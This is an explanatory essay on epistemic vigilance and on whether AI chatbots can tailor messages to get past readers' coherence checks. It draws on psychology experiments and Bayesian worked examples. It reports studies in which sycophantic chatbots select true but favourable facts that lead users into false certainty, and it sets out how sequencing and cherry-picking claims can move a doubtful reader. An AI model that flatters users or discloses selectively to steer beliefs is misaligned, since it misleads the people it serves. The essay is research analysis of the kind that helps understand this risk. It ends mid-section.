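# Tailored Messages and the Reader's Check Against Prior Beliefs

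## How readers check a message against what they already believe

People tend to reject a claim that clashes with what they already believe. They do this through coherence checking, which means judging a message by whether it fits the beliefs that come to mind as they understand it. Coherence checking is one of the mental processes, together called epistemic vigilance, that people use to guard against misinformation from others. It matters in practice for conversational AI because a model can learn a good deal about a person's beliefs in a few minutes of conversation and shape its claims to suit them. It is still unclear how much this adds to persuasion. Adding personal information to a persuasive message has usually made it only slightly more effective, but conversations that answer a person's own stated reasons have shifted firmly held beliefs.

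### The risk in listening to others

*Epistemic Vigilance* (Sperber, Clément and colleagues, 2010) sets out the theory that most later work draws on. It starts with the question of why listeners should be on guard at all. Other people are wrong no more often than we are, since each of us is one of the "other people" to everyone else, and they know things we don't. If honest error were the only danger, a listener might do well to trust everyone's competence blindly.

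Listeners risk being misled because they want true and relevant information, while speakers want to produce some effect in them and do best to choose whatever message is most likely to produce it, true or false. When a true message and a false one would work equally well, the true one is slightly better for the speaker because it is easier to manage. Listeners who believed everything would end up worse off for listening, and over evolutionary time they would stop. Since humans still listen to each other, Sperber and his co-authors infer that people must calibrate their trust well enough for communication to be beneficial on average. This argument from function gives a reason to expect defences of some kind, but it doesn't show how well any particular defence works.

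Vigilance in this sense is compatible with trust, but not with blind trust. Sperber and colleagues compare it to walking through a crowded street. We trust strangers not to bump into us, but we also track where they are going, mostly without noticing, and pay closer attention when somebody behaves oddly.

### Who is speaking, and what they claim

A listener can exercise two kinds of vigilance. The first, source vigilance, means judging a message by the competence, honesty and interests of its sender. A reliable informant must have the information and be willing to share it, and both conditions vary with the topic and the occasion. In the paper's example, a friend named Joan is generally reliable about Japanese prints, but less so when she is selling one. Judging every speaker this finely takes effort, so people often rely on general impressions, which they form very quickly. In one experiment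 that the paper reviews, people rated the trustworthiness of faces after seeing them for a tenth of a second, and their ratings correlated at 0.73 with ratings people made with no time limit. Such impressions may not be accurate, and research on lie detection shows that even trained people find it hard to spot a liar from behaviour.

Vigilance towards the content means judging whether a claim is believable, whoever makes it. A few claims can be judged on their own. A logical proof is believable even from a known liar, and "I am mute" is false whenever someone says it aloud. Listeners have to judge nearly all other claims against their prior beliefs, meaning what they believed before the message arrived and how strongly. By the age of two, children often try to correct statements they believe to be false.

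### How the check works

The check begins with understanding the message. Words alone rarely settle what a speaker means, so the listener has to supply background to work it out. Suppose Barbara has asked Joan to bring champagne to a dinner, Andy objects that champagne is expensive, and Barbara replies that Joan has money. Andy thinks Joan is an underpaid junior academic. He still takes Barbara to mean that Joan can easily afford champagne, because that would be worth knowing if it were true. It would fit his beliefs better if Barbara meant only that Joan has some money as opposed to none, but that is true of most people and hardly worth saying. Sperber and colleagues theorize that listeners always interpret a sentence as though they were going to accept it, even though they have not yet accepted it.

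To reach that reading, Andy has had to recall some of his beliefs about Joan and the price of champagne. He draws inferences from these beliefs and the new claim together, which is how he works out what the claim amounts to. The inferences may lead him to a conclusion he could not have drawn before, make him more or less sure of something he already believed, or reveal a contradiction. Here they reveal a contradiction, because buying champagne with ease does not fit his belief that Joan earns a junior salary. A further process then starts, whose only function is to decide what to believe.

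A message can conflict with a reader's beliefs without logically contradicting them. For example, someone who believes that Gil is a doctor may hear that he is 22. Both could be true, and they conflict only because of a third belief, that medical training takes many years. The word "clash" covers both outright contradictions and strong mismatches between a claim and what the reader already believes.

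Readers check a message only against the beliefs they activated to understand it. Nobody could test each new sentence against everything they know, which the paper calls a person's "mental encyclopaedia". Even retrieving a modest selection of relevant beliefs just to test a claim would take a lot of effort if people did it for every sentence they heard. Using only the beliefs already active from comprehension takes very little extra effort, but it makes the test incomplete. A belief that bears directly on the claim plays no part if nothing in the sentence brings it to mind, and the paper points out that a speaker can sometimes persuade a doubtful listener by reminding him of one.

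### What happens after a contradiction

When new information comes from our own senses, we accept it without deliberating. If you think Joan is in the garden and then hear her voice in the living room, you change your mind. Information from other people is different because they may be wrong or lying. Sperber and colleagues describe three outcomes in this case, which depend on how much the listener trusts the speaker and how firmly the listener holds the challenged belief.

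If the speaker seems unreliable, the listener rejects the claim, as when a drunk in the street reports a white elephant around the corner. If the speaker has authority on the matter and the listener's own belief is loosely held, the listener corrects the belief. For example, if you had guessed from Gil's looks that he was in his early twenties and he says he is 29, you accept it because he should know his own age.

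The check is hard when you have some confidence on both sides. Gil still looks to be in his early twenties, but now Lucy tells you that he must be in his early thirties. Lucy is usually sensible and so are you, and she too is guessing. You have to either change your estimate or trust Lucy a little less, and you can't tell which from the disagreement alone. On this account, people are expected to make the smallest change that restores consistency. If one option is obviously smaller, they may never notice the other. Otherwise they usually have to decide consciously, which means thinking about their own beliefs and how good the grounds for them are.

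The 2010 account describes several of its own assumptions as "rather speculative", and it is disputed whether the check is automatic. The philosophical paper *Belief* defends the rival "Spinozan" view, on which people believe whatever they process, often without first checking it against their prior beliefs, and reject it only afterwards, with effort. Reading experiments provide evidence relevant to this dispute. The 2010 account is still in use. *AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science* (2026) describes a fast appraisal that determines whether slower evaluation follows, and applies the idea to people who work with AI.

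### Mercier's version

Hugo Mercier, a cognitive scientist in Paris who co-wrote the 2010 paper with six others, has since developed the theory under different names. In a 2024 interview on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, he called the whole set of defences "open vigilance", which he described as a rebranding of epistemic vigilance. The word "open" reflects the defences' role in letting people accept information from others. Chimpanzees mostly ignore a human who points to where something is, whereas people take in vastly more from one another than any other great ape does. Mercier argues that people can do this safely because they check what they hear.

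He calls the most basic of these defences plausibility checking, and it closely resembles coherence checking. If someone tells you that there is an elephant in your backyard, you have to picture the scene to understand the sentence, and you then notice that it fits badly with what you know about elephants and backyards. In *Obstacles to the spread of unintuitive beliefs*, Mercier, Majima and colleagues (2019) state that the more a message conflicts with people's existing beliefs, the more likely they are to reject it. The 2010 paper concentrates on what happens once a contradiction has appeared, while this graded principle also covers claims that merely sound unlikely.

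Studies of advice-taking indicate how strong this resistance is. In a typical experiment, a person makes a numerical estimate, sees somebody else's, and may then revise. Researchers divide the distance the person moved by the distance between the two estimates, so someone who starts at 60, sees 80 and settles on 65 has given the advice a weight of 0.25. Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information*, report that people usually move between 20% and 30% of the way toward the other estimate. They also cite an experiment in which people who saw the advice before forming an opinion weighed it roughly evenly.

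People may favour their own estimates because they know the reasons behind them but not the reasons behind someone else's. Trouche and colleagues tested this by asking 99 Americans to estimate life expectancy in eight countries, then showing them each answer again beside a stranger's. On one question, the researchers presented an arbitrary number as the participant's own earlier answer and the participant's real answer as the stranger's. Seventy-six people reported noticing nothing. Across four experiments of this kind, participants who missed the swap leaned towards the number they thought was theirs, even though any reasons they'd had supported the other one. The researchers interpret this as a built-in caution towards other people's claims. The results are clearer evidence against some rival explanations than for that one, and the experiment used questions in which few people have much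 at stake, such as life expectancy in Brazil.

In Mercier's account, argument and trust can each overcome people's resistance to a claim they find implausible. An argument can show them that the claim follows from things they already accept. In a pilot study of trust by Mercier and colleagues, participants judged which of two squiggly lines was longer, and 71% got the critical pair wrong. They then saw the answer of a source that had built up a good record on the earlier pairs, and about three quarters of those who had been wrong switched. Participants in a later experiment deferred less when they only read a description of the source's competence and did not see its record build up.

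### Which mistakes people make more often

Mercier thinks people go wrong more by rejecting good information than by accepting bad information. He told 80,000 Hours that vaccine sceptics, believers in stolen elections and conspiracy theorists have all heard the accurate account somewhere and rejected it. That is probably true, but it doesn't show whether they had already accepted the false account. Someone who had would reject the true one because it conflicts with what they believe, and their original mistake would still be believing too easily.

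*Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) provides better evidence. It pooled 67 papers in which 194,438 people from 40 countries rated the accuracy of news items. Participants told true news from false quite well, but, as Mercier describes, they doubted true items more than they believed false ones. The difference was 0.32 standard deviations (a standard deviation is the typical spread of answers in a sample). This bias towards doubt was small and depended on the answer scale. It was about half a standard deviation in studies with a four-point scale and close to zero in those with a seven-point scale.

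Politics made a larger difference. Pfänder and Altay found that participants had a clear bias towards doubting headlines that favoured the other side, at roughly 0.58 standard deviations, and no reliable bias when headlines favoured their own side. Participants were about equally good at separating true from false headlines in both cases. These results are what the theory would predict, although a headline's party slant is only a rough guide to whether it contradicts a given reader's beliefs.

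Audiences for headlines, advertisements and campaign slogans seldom know how competent the sender is, often suspect the sender's motives, and get no chance to argue back. With little else to go on, they react mainly to whether the message agrees with what they already believe. Mercier's *How Good Are We At Evaluating Communicated Information?* (2021) concludes, for reasons like these, that people are largely immune to mass persuasion.

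### Kinds of tailoring and how studies measure their effect

A mass message is the same for everyone who sees it. Tailoring, or personalization, means changing a message to suit a particular recipient. Tailoring practices differ considerably in what the persuader needs to know.

Trait-based tailoring selects messages by characteristics such as age, sex, party or personality. For example, a town council that wants to close a shopping street to cars might send pensioners a leaflet about safer crossings and young parents one about cleaner air, guessing that each group cares about that issue. The guess may be wrong for any particular person. Reason-based tailoring responds to the beliefs and reasons a person has stated or revealed. If a shopkeeper on the street says she opposes the closure because her customers come by car, the council can address that belief by sending her figures on what happened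 to shops' takings in streets that closed to cars. Microtargeting, the practice of sending different persuasive messages to different people based on data about them, usually involves traits because voter files and advertising databases mostly contain that kind of data.

When researchers test tailored messages, a message's total effect is easy to confuse with the personalization effect, which is the extra persuasion gained by adding personal information, compared with the same persuader without it. Suppose that support for the closure averages 50 on a scale from 0 to 100 among residents who read nothing, 56 among those who read a standard leaflet, and 57 among those who read a tailored one. The tailored leaflet has raised support by 7 points, but the personalization effect is 1 point, so a tailored message can be quite persuasive even when the tailoring adds almost nothing.

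Those figures are in percentage points, here meaning points on a 0–100 scale. Other studies report change in standard deviations, often called Cohen's d, so that researchers can compare results from different scales. Converting between the two requires knowing how spread out the sample's answers are. If residents' answers have a standard deviation of 25 points, a shift of 5 points is 0.2 standard deviations. In a town where people mostly agreed and the standard deviation was 10, the same shift would be 0.5. Both units describe averages, so an average shift of 5 points could mean that everybody moved a little or that one resident in ten moved by 50 points.

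## Why a message built on the reader's own beliefs could pass the check

If listeners reject whatever clashes with their beliefs, a speaker has good reason to learn what those beliefs are, as Sperber and colleagues point out. A speaker who expects resistance is better off with a listener who checks her claim for coherence than with one who dismisses her outright, because the first listener will accept the claim if it starts to fit his beliefs. His reliance on coherence may let her "get past his defences and convince him after all".

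The writer can remind the reader of a belief that favours her claim, or tell him something else that he would accept on her word and that makes the claim more plausible.

In the paper's example, Andy and Barbara are in Boston, gossiping about their friend Steve. Andy says that Steve doesn't seem to have a girlfriend these days. Barbara thinks he does, but she expects Andy to disagree if she simply says so. Instead, she says that Steve has been visiting New York a lot lately. Andy may have noticed the trips himself, and if not, he will probably believe her, because they don't contradict anything he thinks. Once he takes the trips into account, he can much more easily accept that Steve has a girlfriend in New York.

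In a second version, Andy mentions the trips himself but still says that Steve seems to be single, because he hasn't made the connection. Barbara only has to say that if Steve goes to New York, it may be to see a girlfriend. She doesn't need to add any new fact.

Barbara is open about what she wants Andy to believe. He understands her hint and can still answer that Steve's mother lives in New York. But by starting from things he was willing to accept, she has got him to consider a conclusion he would have rejected if she had simply asserted it.

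### The argument and its premises

The argument that tailoring can defeat coherence checking extends what Barbara did to a longer exchange. Readers compare a claim only with the beliefs that came to mind as they understood it. The argument rests on this limit and on two assumptions. The first is that a persuader who knows those beliefs can choose claims that fit them. The second is that a series of such claims can lead a reader to a conclusion she would have rejected if told it outright.

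These premises need different kinds of support. The claim that the reader's check is limited is a psychological hypothesis. Whether a persuader can know a reader's beliefs well enough is an empirical question, and for language models the answer depends on what they can infer from a conversation. The last premise is about how beliefs combine, so arithmetic can show whether it is possible.

A message can also fit a reader's beliefs and still be false. *AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science* points out that a misconception leads the reader's check to pass wrong claims that agree with it and doubt correct ones that don't. The paper's example is a student who asks why a dropped ball bounces a little lower each time. If the student thinks that energy gets used up, they will find nothing wrong with the answer that each bounce uses up some of the ball's energy. The correct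 answer, that some of the energy turns into heat and sound, may seem odd to them. A persuader who knew about the misconception could base a message on it.

### A worked example

Take the shopkeeper who opposes closing her street to cars because her customers drive. Let C be the claim that closing a shopping street to cars usually raises shops' takings. Suppose she gives C a probability of 0.10 and accepts a report only if, given her current beliefs, it has at least a 0.3 probability of being true. If the council simply tells her C, she rejects it.

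The council writes to her instead about another town, where takings rose after a street closed to cars. If C is true, takings rise in any given town with probability 0.9. If C is false, they still rise with probability 0.3, because shops do well for all sorts of reasons. She doesn't know which is the case, so she has to weigh the two possibilities by how likely she thinks each one is:

0.10 × 0.9 + 0.90 × 0.3 = 0.36

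That is above 0.3, so she accepts the report. She then revises her belief in C by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. The case where C is true contributes 0.09 of the 0.36, so her new belief is 0.09 / 0.36 = 0.25. The council then sends similar news from a second town, and later from a third.

| Report | Belief in C before | Chance she gives the report | Belief in C after |
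|---|---|---|---|
| First town | 0.10 | 0.36 | 0.25 |
| Second town | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Third town | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.75 |

Every report passes her check, and she ends up fairly confident of a claim she would have rejected at the start. Each report also makes the next one look more likely. After the second report, she would accept C itself if the council stated it.

The example depends on her checking the reports one at a time. Before she has read any of them, the chance that all three are true is 0.097, so if she judged them together she would reject them, just as she rejects C. Unlike a leaflet, which presents its claims together, a conversation presents them one at a time and gives the listener time to absorb each one.

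The order of the claims also matters. Suppose the council has a stronger piece of evidence, with probability 0.9 if C is true and 0.1 if it is false. If it came first, she would give it a probability of 0.18 and reject it. After two of the weaker reports, she would give it a probability of 0.50, accept it, and raise her belief in C from 0.50 to 0.90. A persuader who can tell how much her belief has changed knows when to present the stronger evidence, rather than risk wasting it by presenting it too early.

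### What the shopkeeper overlooks

The shopkeeper has made no mistake in her arithmetic. If the council had drawn three towns at random and takings had risen in all of them, 0.75 would be the right place to end. But suppose the council looked at ten towns and wrote to her about three where takings rose. All she has really learned is that takings rose in at least three towns out of ten. That is practically certain if C is true. If C is false it still has a probability of 0.62, because about three rises in ten are what she should expect anyway. Her belief ought to be

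0.10 / (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.62) ≈ 0.15

which is barely higher than where she began. The gap between 0.15 and 0.75 comes entirely from ignoring how the council chose its examples.

Checking the content more carefully would not have helped her. The three reports are true, and each is plausible given what she already believed, so she could look up all of them and find nothing wrong. She needed to know how the council had picked them, which is a matter for source vigilance. Misleading someone with statements that are each true is called paltering, and selecting evidence is one way to do it.

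In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) analysed how a fully suspicious buyer would respond to a salesman who can withhold facts about his product but cannot misstate them. When the buyer can tell that something is missing, she assumes the worst about it, so the salesman does best by disclosing everything. In another version, the buyer can only take in a limited number of facts. The salesman shows her the most favourable ones, and she assumes that none of the others is better than the worst she has seen. The shopkeeper's 0.15 comes from the same reasoning, applied to a message with room for three facts out of ten. If the council had had room for all ten but sent only three, she should have concluded that takings failed to rise in the other seven towns, and her belief in C would have dropped to about four in a million.

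Milgrom's buyer is hard to fool because she knows what the salesman wants and how many facts he has. Milgrom mentions, but does not explore, the case in which she cannot verify that number. People talking to a chatbot are usually in this position, because they cannot count the things it might have mentioned. They also cannot always rely on a rival persuader to fill in what is missing. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts found that a sophisticated and well-informed decision-maker may not need competing sources, but that competition is not generally enough for one who lacks either quality.

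Many people reason much less suspiciously than this. In *What You See Is All There Is*, Enke ran experiments in which participants formed beliefs from a selected sample of information. A substantial fraction of them used only the information they saw and treated its average as the average of all the information. Many did not even think of the missing information. Enke's motivation was that news sources often choose what to share by how closely it matches their audience's prior beliefs. A persuader would choose claims the same way to get past a coherence check.

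### Messages that fit may change little

A report that fits what a reader already believes tells her little she didn't expect, so it gives her little reason to change her mind. Schwartzstein and Sunderam (2019) formalized this trade-off between fitting beliefs and changing them in *Using Models to Persuade*. In their theory, the persuader supplies no new facts, only an interpretation of facts that both sides already know. The receiver adopts it if it makes those facts more likely than her own interpretation did.

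In one of their examples, Pat is thinking of investing in a fund. He believes that one such fund in five is good, and he will invest only if he comes to think this one is at least 50% likely to be good. The fund had high returns last year. Pat believes good funds have high returns 75% of the time and bad ones 25% of the time, so by his beliefs the chance of high returns was 35%. Seeing them raises his confidence that the fund is good from 20% to 43%, which isn't quite enough for him to invest.

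A broker who wants the sale could tell Pat that only good funds have high returns. That would make this fund certain to be good, but it would also mean that high returns had only a 20% chance of occurring. The broker's story explains the known facts worse than Pat's own view does, so Pat finds it too good to be true. In the most favourable story he will accept, some bad funds have high returns as well, and the chance that this fund is good is 57%. If he had started out thinking that only one fund in ten was good, no story he would accept could have persuaded him to invest.

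As in the example, an interpretation can multiply a person's belief in something by at most one divided by the probability that the interpretation gives to the known facts. The same limit applies to the shopkeeper. She accepts only reports she gave at least a 0.3 chance, so a single report can multiply her belief in C by at most 1 / 0.3, or about 3.3. That could raise her belief from 0.10 to at most about 0.33. If she accepted only reports she gave at least a 0.8 chance, each could multiply her belief by at most 1.25.

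This is a serious objection to the idea that one well-fitted message could overturn a belief. It is weaker against a series of messages, because the limit applies to each message separately and their effects multiply. Even the strict shopkeeper could in principle go from 0.10 to 0.75, though it would take at least ten reports. The persuader would need enough suitable material for all of them and a reader willing to keep listening.

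Real readers probably also move less than Bayes' rule tells them to. If the shopkeeper moved only a quarter as far as each report warrants, the three reports would leave her at 0.24, and she would still reject C when the council stated it. A fourth report would bring her to 0.30, just enough to accept C. People moved about that far in the advice-taking studies that Trouche and colleagues describe, but those studies asked for numerical guesses, so the one-quarter figure is only a rough guide to how people respond to arguments.

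Competition also makes persuasion harder. Schwartzstein and Sunderam show that when several persuaders interpret the same facts, each needs a story that fits the facts better than the others' stories do. This pushes them towards stories in which the facts were expected all along, which give the audience no reason to change its mind. In a private conversation with one chatbot, there is no competing persuader.

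Their theory also supports tailoring, because a story that fits one person's beliefs may fit another's badly. They construct cases in which a persuader can win over two people with separate private messages but not with any message that both can see. The less alike the two people's beliefs are, the harder it is to persuade them together.

Like the shopkeeper, the receivers in this theory don't allow for the persuader having chosen his story after seeing the facts. In another example, an entrepreneur's first two companies failed and the next three succeeded. An investor who counts all five equally gives the sixth a 57% chance of succeeding. A promoter says that things are different now and only the last three matter, which raises the estimate to 80%. The promoter's story makes the record about five times as likely as the investor's does, even though the investor's is correct in the example.

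### When the conclusion comes into view

So far the shopkeeper has updated her belief in C after every report, but she might not. Andy knew about Steve's trips and drew no conclusions from them. She could likewise accept three pieces of news about other towns without asking what they imply for her own street. Her belief in C would then still be 0.10 when the council stated it, and C would clash with her existing beliefs at that point.

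She could work through the reports and change her mind, as Barbara hoped Andy would. She could also go back and doubt one of the reports, or decide that the council is less trustworthy than she had thought. If people make the smallest change that restores consistency, she will probably distrust the council when she cares about the belief under attack but not about the council.

A reader's suspicion can undo most of a persuader's gain even if she never catches a false statement. Suppose the shopkeeper starts at even odds on whether the council picks towns at random or picks three favourable ones out of ten. Three favourable reports are much more likely from a council that selects, so after reading them she should be 87% sure that it does, and her belief in C should be only 0.23.

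A persuader might avoid the clash by leaving the conclusion unstated, but the reader may then fail to reach it, as the second version of the story about Steve shows. Making the connection for her makes her more likely to see it, but it also makes the persuader's aim more obvious.

### Strengthening a belief and changing one

It is easier to make someone surer of something she already thinks than to lead her to a conclusion she doubts. If the shopkeeper had believed C at 0.75 from the start, she would have given the first report a probability of 0.75 and the second 0.84, and they would have raised her belief in C to 0.90 and then 0.96. Claims like these pass the check easily, and the persuader only has to know which way she leans. Her belief also moves less than it would if she had started out doubtful, although going from fairly sure to nearly certain may be what makes a person act.

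Recent formal work on agreeable chatbots mostly studies how they strengthen users' existing beliefs. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) simulated conversations between a chatbot that tends to validate its users and a user who reasons perfectly by Bayes' rule. The user starts at even odds on a question such as whether vaccines are safe. In each round, she voices an opinion picked at random in proportion to her current beliefs. The chatbot has two facts, each with a 60% chance of pointing to the truth, and replies with one. An impartial chatbot picks at random, while an agreeable one picks whichever better supports what she has just said. The researchers ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each setting and counted how often the user became 99% sure of the false answer.

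They found that a user who thought the chatbot was impartial became certain of something false more often as it pandered to her more, even when it could state only true facts. The increase was already detectable when one reply in ten was chosen to please her. This user reasons better than any real person, but the chatbot's selection of facts still misled her because she misunderstood how it chose them.

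Chandra and colleagues then simulated a user who knew that the chatbot might be pandering and estimated how much as the conversation went on. She did far better but could still be misled, more often by a chatbot limited to true facts than by one that could also make facts up. The researchers suspect that selecting true facts is harder to detect statistically than inventing false ones. Her remaining risk is small, however. Someone who starts at even odds and reasons from a correct picture of the sender can become 99% sure of a falsehood in at most about one conversation in 99, averaged over the degrees of pandering they considered possible. Most of the harm in the simulations therefore comes from not knowing about the selection, as it does for the shopkeeper.

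The simulated chatbot supports whatever the user has just said rather than promoting a conclusion of its own, so it leads some users to the truth and others away from it, depending on how the first few exchanges go. When the researchers raised the user's initial confidence in the true answer, false certainty became rarer. The simulations are evidence that true information that fits an opinion can strengthen it in someone already leaning towards it. They don't test whether a chatbot could persuade a firm opponent.

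The same limit applies to an experiment on real people. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026), 557 participants tried to guess the rule behind the sequence 2-4-6, with a chatbot supplying further examples over three rounds. The rule was that all three numbers were even. In one condition, the chatbot chose examples to match the participant's current guess, so someone who thought the numbers went up by two might see 8-10-12. That example fits the rule but doesn't help the participant find it. Only 8.4% of these participants found the rule, compared with 29.5% of those who saw random sequences of even numbers.

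An ordinary chatbot with no special instructions did no better, with 5.9% of people finding the rule, and it raised people's confidence about as much as chatbots instructed to be agreeable. When the examples deliberately contradicted people's guesses, 14.1% found the rule, which was not reliably more than the 8.4% who found it when the examples agreed with their guesses. The clear benefit came from examples chosen without regard to the guess. Batista and Griffiths also proved that when a chatbot draws its examples from the user's own hypothesis, users' beliefs on average do not move towards the truth, but each user grows more certain of her first guess. Participants had held their guesses for only a few minutes and had nothing invested in them.

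Changing a belief is harder, because the persuader has to find claims that the reader will think plausible while she still doubts the conclusion, and that she will also count as evidence for it. There may not be many. The council could learn little about which claims to use from the shopkeeper's age or the party she votes for, but it can tell from her stated reason that it should look for figures on takings. This is some reason to expect reason-based tailoring to work better than trait-based tailoring, provided that suitable evidence exists.

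### Teachers do this too

Good teachers also start from what their students already accept and proceed in steps that make sense to them. A student who knows that energy is never lost can see why a bouncing ball must be turning some of its energy into heat and sound, and will understand this better than one who takes it on authority. *AI as a Partner* argues that people learn by checking a new claim against prior knowledge and reasoning about why it holds. A message is therefore not deceptive just because it passes the check, or because someone designed it to pass.

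The difference is whether the steps are true and fairly represent the rest of the evidence. Suppose takings had in fact risen in nine of the ten towns, and the council described only three because people wouldn't read a letter about all nine. The shopkeeper would have received the same three reports and moved to the same 0.75, but she would now be closer to the truth than a suspicious reader who stopped at 0.15. In *Persuasion through Selective Disclosure*, Hoffmann, Inderst and Ottaviani (2019) model firms and campaigns that hold personal data about their audience, and show that choosing what to say according to who is listening can leave both sides better off. This depends largely on whether the audience is wary of the data collection.

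Since the content looks the same whether the sender is honest or dishonest, the reader has to judge the sender. Mercier is confident that people are hard to fool partly because they are good at this, but *AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science* replies that his reasoning does not carry over to language models. A confident human speaker has interests that others can weigh and a reputation to lose if he is wrong, while a model sounds just as confident but has nothing at stake in the particular claim. This argument is theoretical and perhaps overstated, since companies do care about their products' reputations and regular users learn where a model tends to go wrong. But users learn this mostly by catching false statements, and someone who has never caught a chatbot in one has learned very little about what it leaves out.

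## What reading experiments show the check catches and misses

The case for tailoring assumes that readers check claims as they read, but only against what comes to mind. Psychologists can test the first assumption with a task in which the truth of a sentence doesn't matter. If people still respond differently to false sentences, they must be checking without being asked.

### Noticing a clash without looking for one

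Richter, Schroeder and Wöhrmann (2008), in *You don't have to believe everything you read*, showed 32 German students short sentences, one word at a time. Some were obviously true, such as "Perfume contains scents", and some obviously false, such as "Soft soap is edible". A tone sounded at one word in each sentence, and the student had to say whether that word was spelled correctly. In the trials that counted, the tone came at the last word, which made the sentence true or false.

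Students took 744 milliseconds on average to confirm a correct spelling when the sentence was true, and 893 when it was false. When the word was misspelled, the gap was only 46 milliseconds, which suggests that false sentences weren't simply harder to read. The researchers concluded that a false sentence sets off an automatic tendency to answer "no", which slows students when the right answer is "yes". In a faster version with 37 students, students took 758 milliseconds to answer "no" about the spelling after a true sentence, and only 697 to answer "yes". Readers apparently lean towards "yes" just as automatically when a sentence is true.

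Claims that are merely unlikely have a similar effect. In Isberner and Richter's *Can readers ignore implausibility?*, 70 students read pairs of sentences such as "Frank has a broken pipe. He calls the plumber." In the implausible version, Frank has a broken leg. Students took 990 milliseconds to confirm the spelling of the last word when it was plausible and 1,103 when it wasn't. Another 67 students only had to say whether the last word had changed colour. Implausibility delayed their "yes" answers by 31 milliseconds and left their "no" answers almost unchanged. The delay was less consistent across sentences than in the spelling task, perhaps because people can judge a colour without taking in the meaning.

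Implausible words did not make "no" answers faster. Isberner and Richter suggest that readers become less ready to accept an unlikely claim but don't reject it outright, since Frank might have had some reason to call a plumber. Wertgen, Richter and Rouet list several later experiments that used the same method and also support routine checking. The delays are good evidence that readers register a clash, but they don't show what readers go on to believe.

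### Whether people believe first and check afterwards

The Spinozan view, that belief comes first, rests largely on experiments by the psychologist Daniel Gilbert. In one, which Sperber and colleagues describe, participants learned supposed Hopi words from sentences such as "A Monishna is a star". Each sentence was followed by the word TRUE or FALSE, and the experimenters sometimes distracted participants while that word was on the screen. Participants later tended to remember the false sentences from those trials as true. Gilbert argued that they had believed each sentence at once and that the distraction had kept them from then rejecting it. In another of his experiments, people read crime reports in which the colour of the print marked some details as false. Those who read under time pressure often took these details as true and recommended prison terms that reflected them.

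But nobody in the Hopi experiment knew anything about monishnas, so they had no beliefs to check the sentences against. Richter and colleagues repeated the design with 36 students and real facts. When students had only weak beliefs about a subject, such as whether toothpaste contains sulphur, distraction reduced their accuracy on false statements from 55% to 45%, much as Gilbert would predict. When they had strong beliefs, accuracy fell only from 83% to 79%. The smaller drop was not statistically reliable, although a study of 36 people could easily miss a small effect.

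In a follow-up, the researchers used only statements that people had strong beliefs about and didn't tell the students which were true. Distraction then made no difference, and students did no better when asked to remember whether each statement was true than when asked only to memorize the statements.

Hasson, Simmons and Todorov (2005) raised a different objection, which Sperber and colleagues take up. Participants had little reason to remember that a monishna is not a star, because nothing follows from it. When Hasson and colleagues used statements whose falsity would be informative, such as "Patrick is a good father", they did not find automatic acceptance.

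Vorms, Harris and Hahn (2019), in *The Role of Plausibility in Acceptance of Novel Propositions*, varied how plausible the statements were. With plausible statements, participants mistook false ones for true more often than the reverse, as Gilbert had found. With implausible statements, they more often mistook true ones for false. People who have lost track of whether a statement was true may fall back on how likely it sounds. The reversal would be hard to explain if they automatically believed everything they read.

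Richter and colleagues think Gilbert's account still holds where readers know little, as when lay people read about medicine. A persuader would therefore meet the least resistance on subjects where the reader has no firm beliefs. If Vorms and her colleagues are right, a distracted reader may remember a plausible falsehood as true even after being warned directly that it is false.

### Errors that readers know enough to catch

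When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, most people answer "two", although many of them know that Noah built it. In the first study of this "Moses illusion", Erickson and Mattson warned participants that some questions might be faulty. People who knew the relevant facts still made this kind of mistake 52% of the time.

People who answer a faulty question might have noticed the error and answered anyway to be helpful. Speckmann and Unkelbach (2020), in *Moses, money, and multiple-choice*, tested this by offering "This question can't be answered in this form" as one of the options. Their 200 American participants still gave the ordinary answer to about 53% of the faulty questions. The researchers then asked directly for the correct names, and when they excluded questions where a participant didn't know the name, the rate was still 52%. In another experiment, students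 who gained or lost 30 cents on each answer did only a little better, falling for 8.1 faulty questions out of 20, compared with 9.6 among students with nothing at stake.

The size of the error matters much more. Nobody is fooled when the question names Nixon instead of Moses, and people miss the wrong name more often when it is closer in meaning to the right one. The position of the error also matters. When Erickson and Mattson put Moses at the start of a statement and asked whether it was true, the error rate fell to about 27%. A common explanation is that readers compare only parts of a sentence with what they remember and settle for a rough match. Moses, like Noah, is a biblical figure, and the question directs attention to the number of animals.

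This helps explain how people can detect false sentences automatically and still miss an error they know enough to catch. The claim about edible soap contradicted something everyone knew, in the very word the students were looking at. Richter and Rapp likewise note that readers routinely detect inconsistencies as long as the relevant information has come to mind. A persuader trying to get a falsehood past a knowledgeable reader would do better to change a background detail slightly than to make the falsehood the main point.

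### What repetition does to known facts

People tend to rate a statement as truer when they have encountered it before, probably because familiar statements are easier to process. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) covers 182 studies of this effect, with 31,184 participants. *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth* (Fazio and colleagues, 2015) reports that repetition made statements seem truer even to people who knew better. Researchers had long assumed that people who knew the Pacific was the largest ocean could not be convinced by repetition that it was the Atlantic. *Is Earth a Perfect Square?* (Lacassagne, Béna and Corneille, 2022) reports that repetition also makes highly implausible statements seem truer.

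A reader can give a claim a higher truth rating and still not believe it, though. Someone who goes from certain to very slightly less certain that the Earth isn't square has moved in the direction these studies measure, but still rejects the claim.

Knowledge can also protect people if they use it. Mattavelli, Bianchi and Motterlini (2025) describe an experiment by Brashier and colleagues in which participants judged the accuracy of false statements, as a fact-checker would. This eliminated the repetition effect, but only for statements participants had relevant knowledge about. In *The Role of Motivation and Prior Knowledge in the Illusory Truth Effect*, a cue meant to motivate participants made no difference even when they had relevant knowledge, so general encouragement may not be enough. Someone who asks "is this true?" when a chatbot first makes a claim should therefore be better protected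 if the chatbot later repeats it, at least on subjects they know about.

### Whether agreeable claims get less scrutiny

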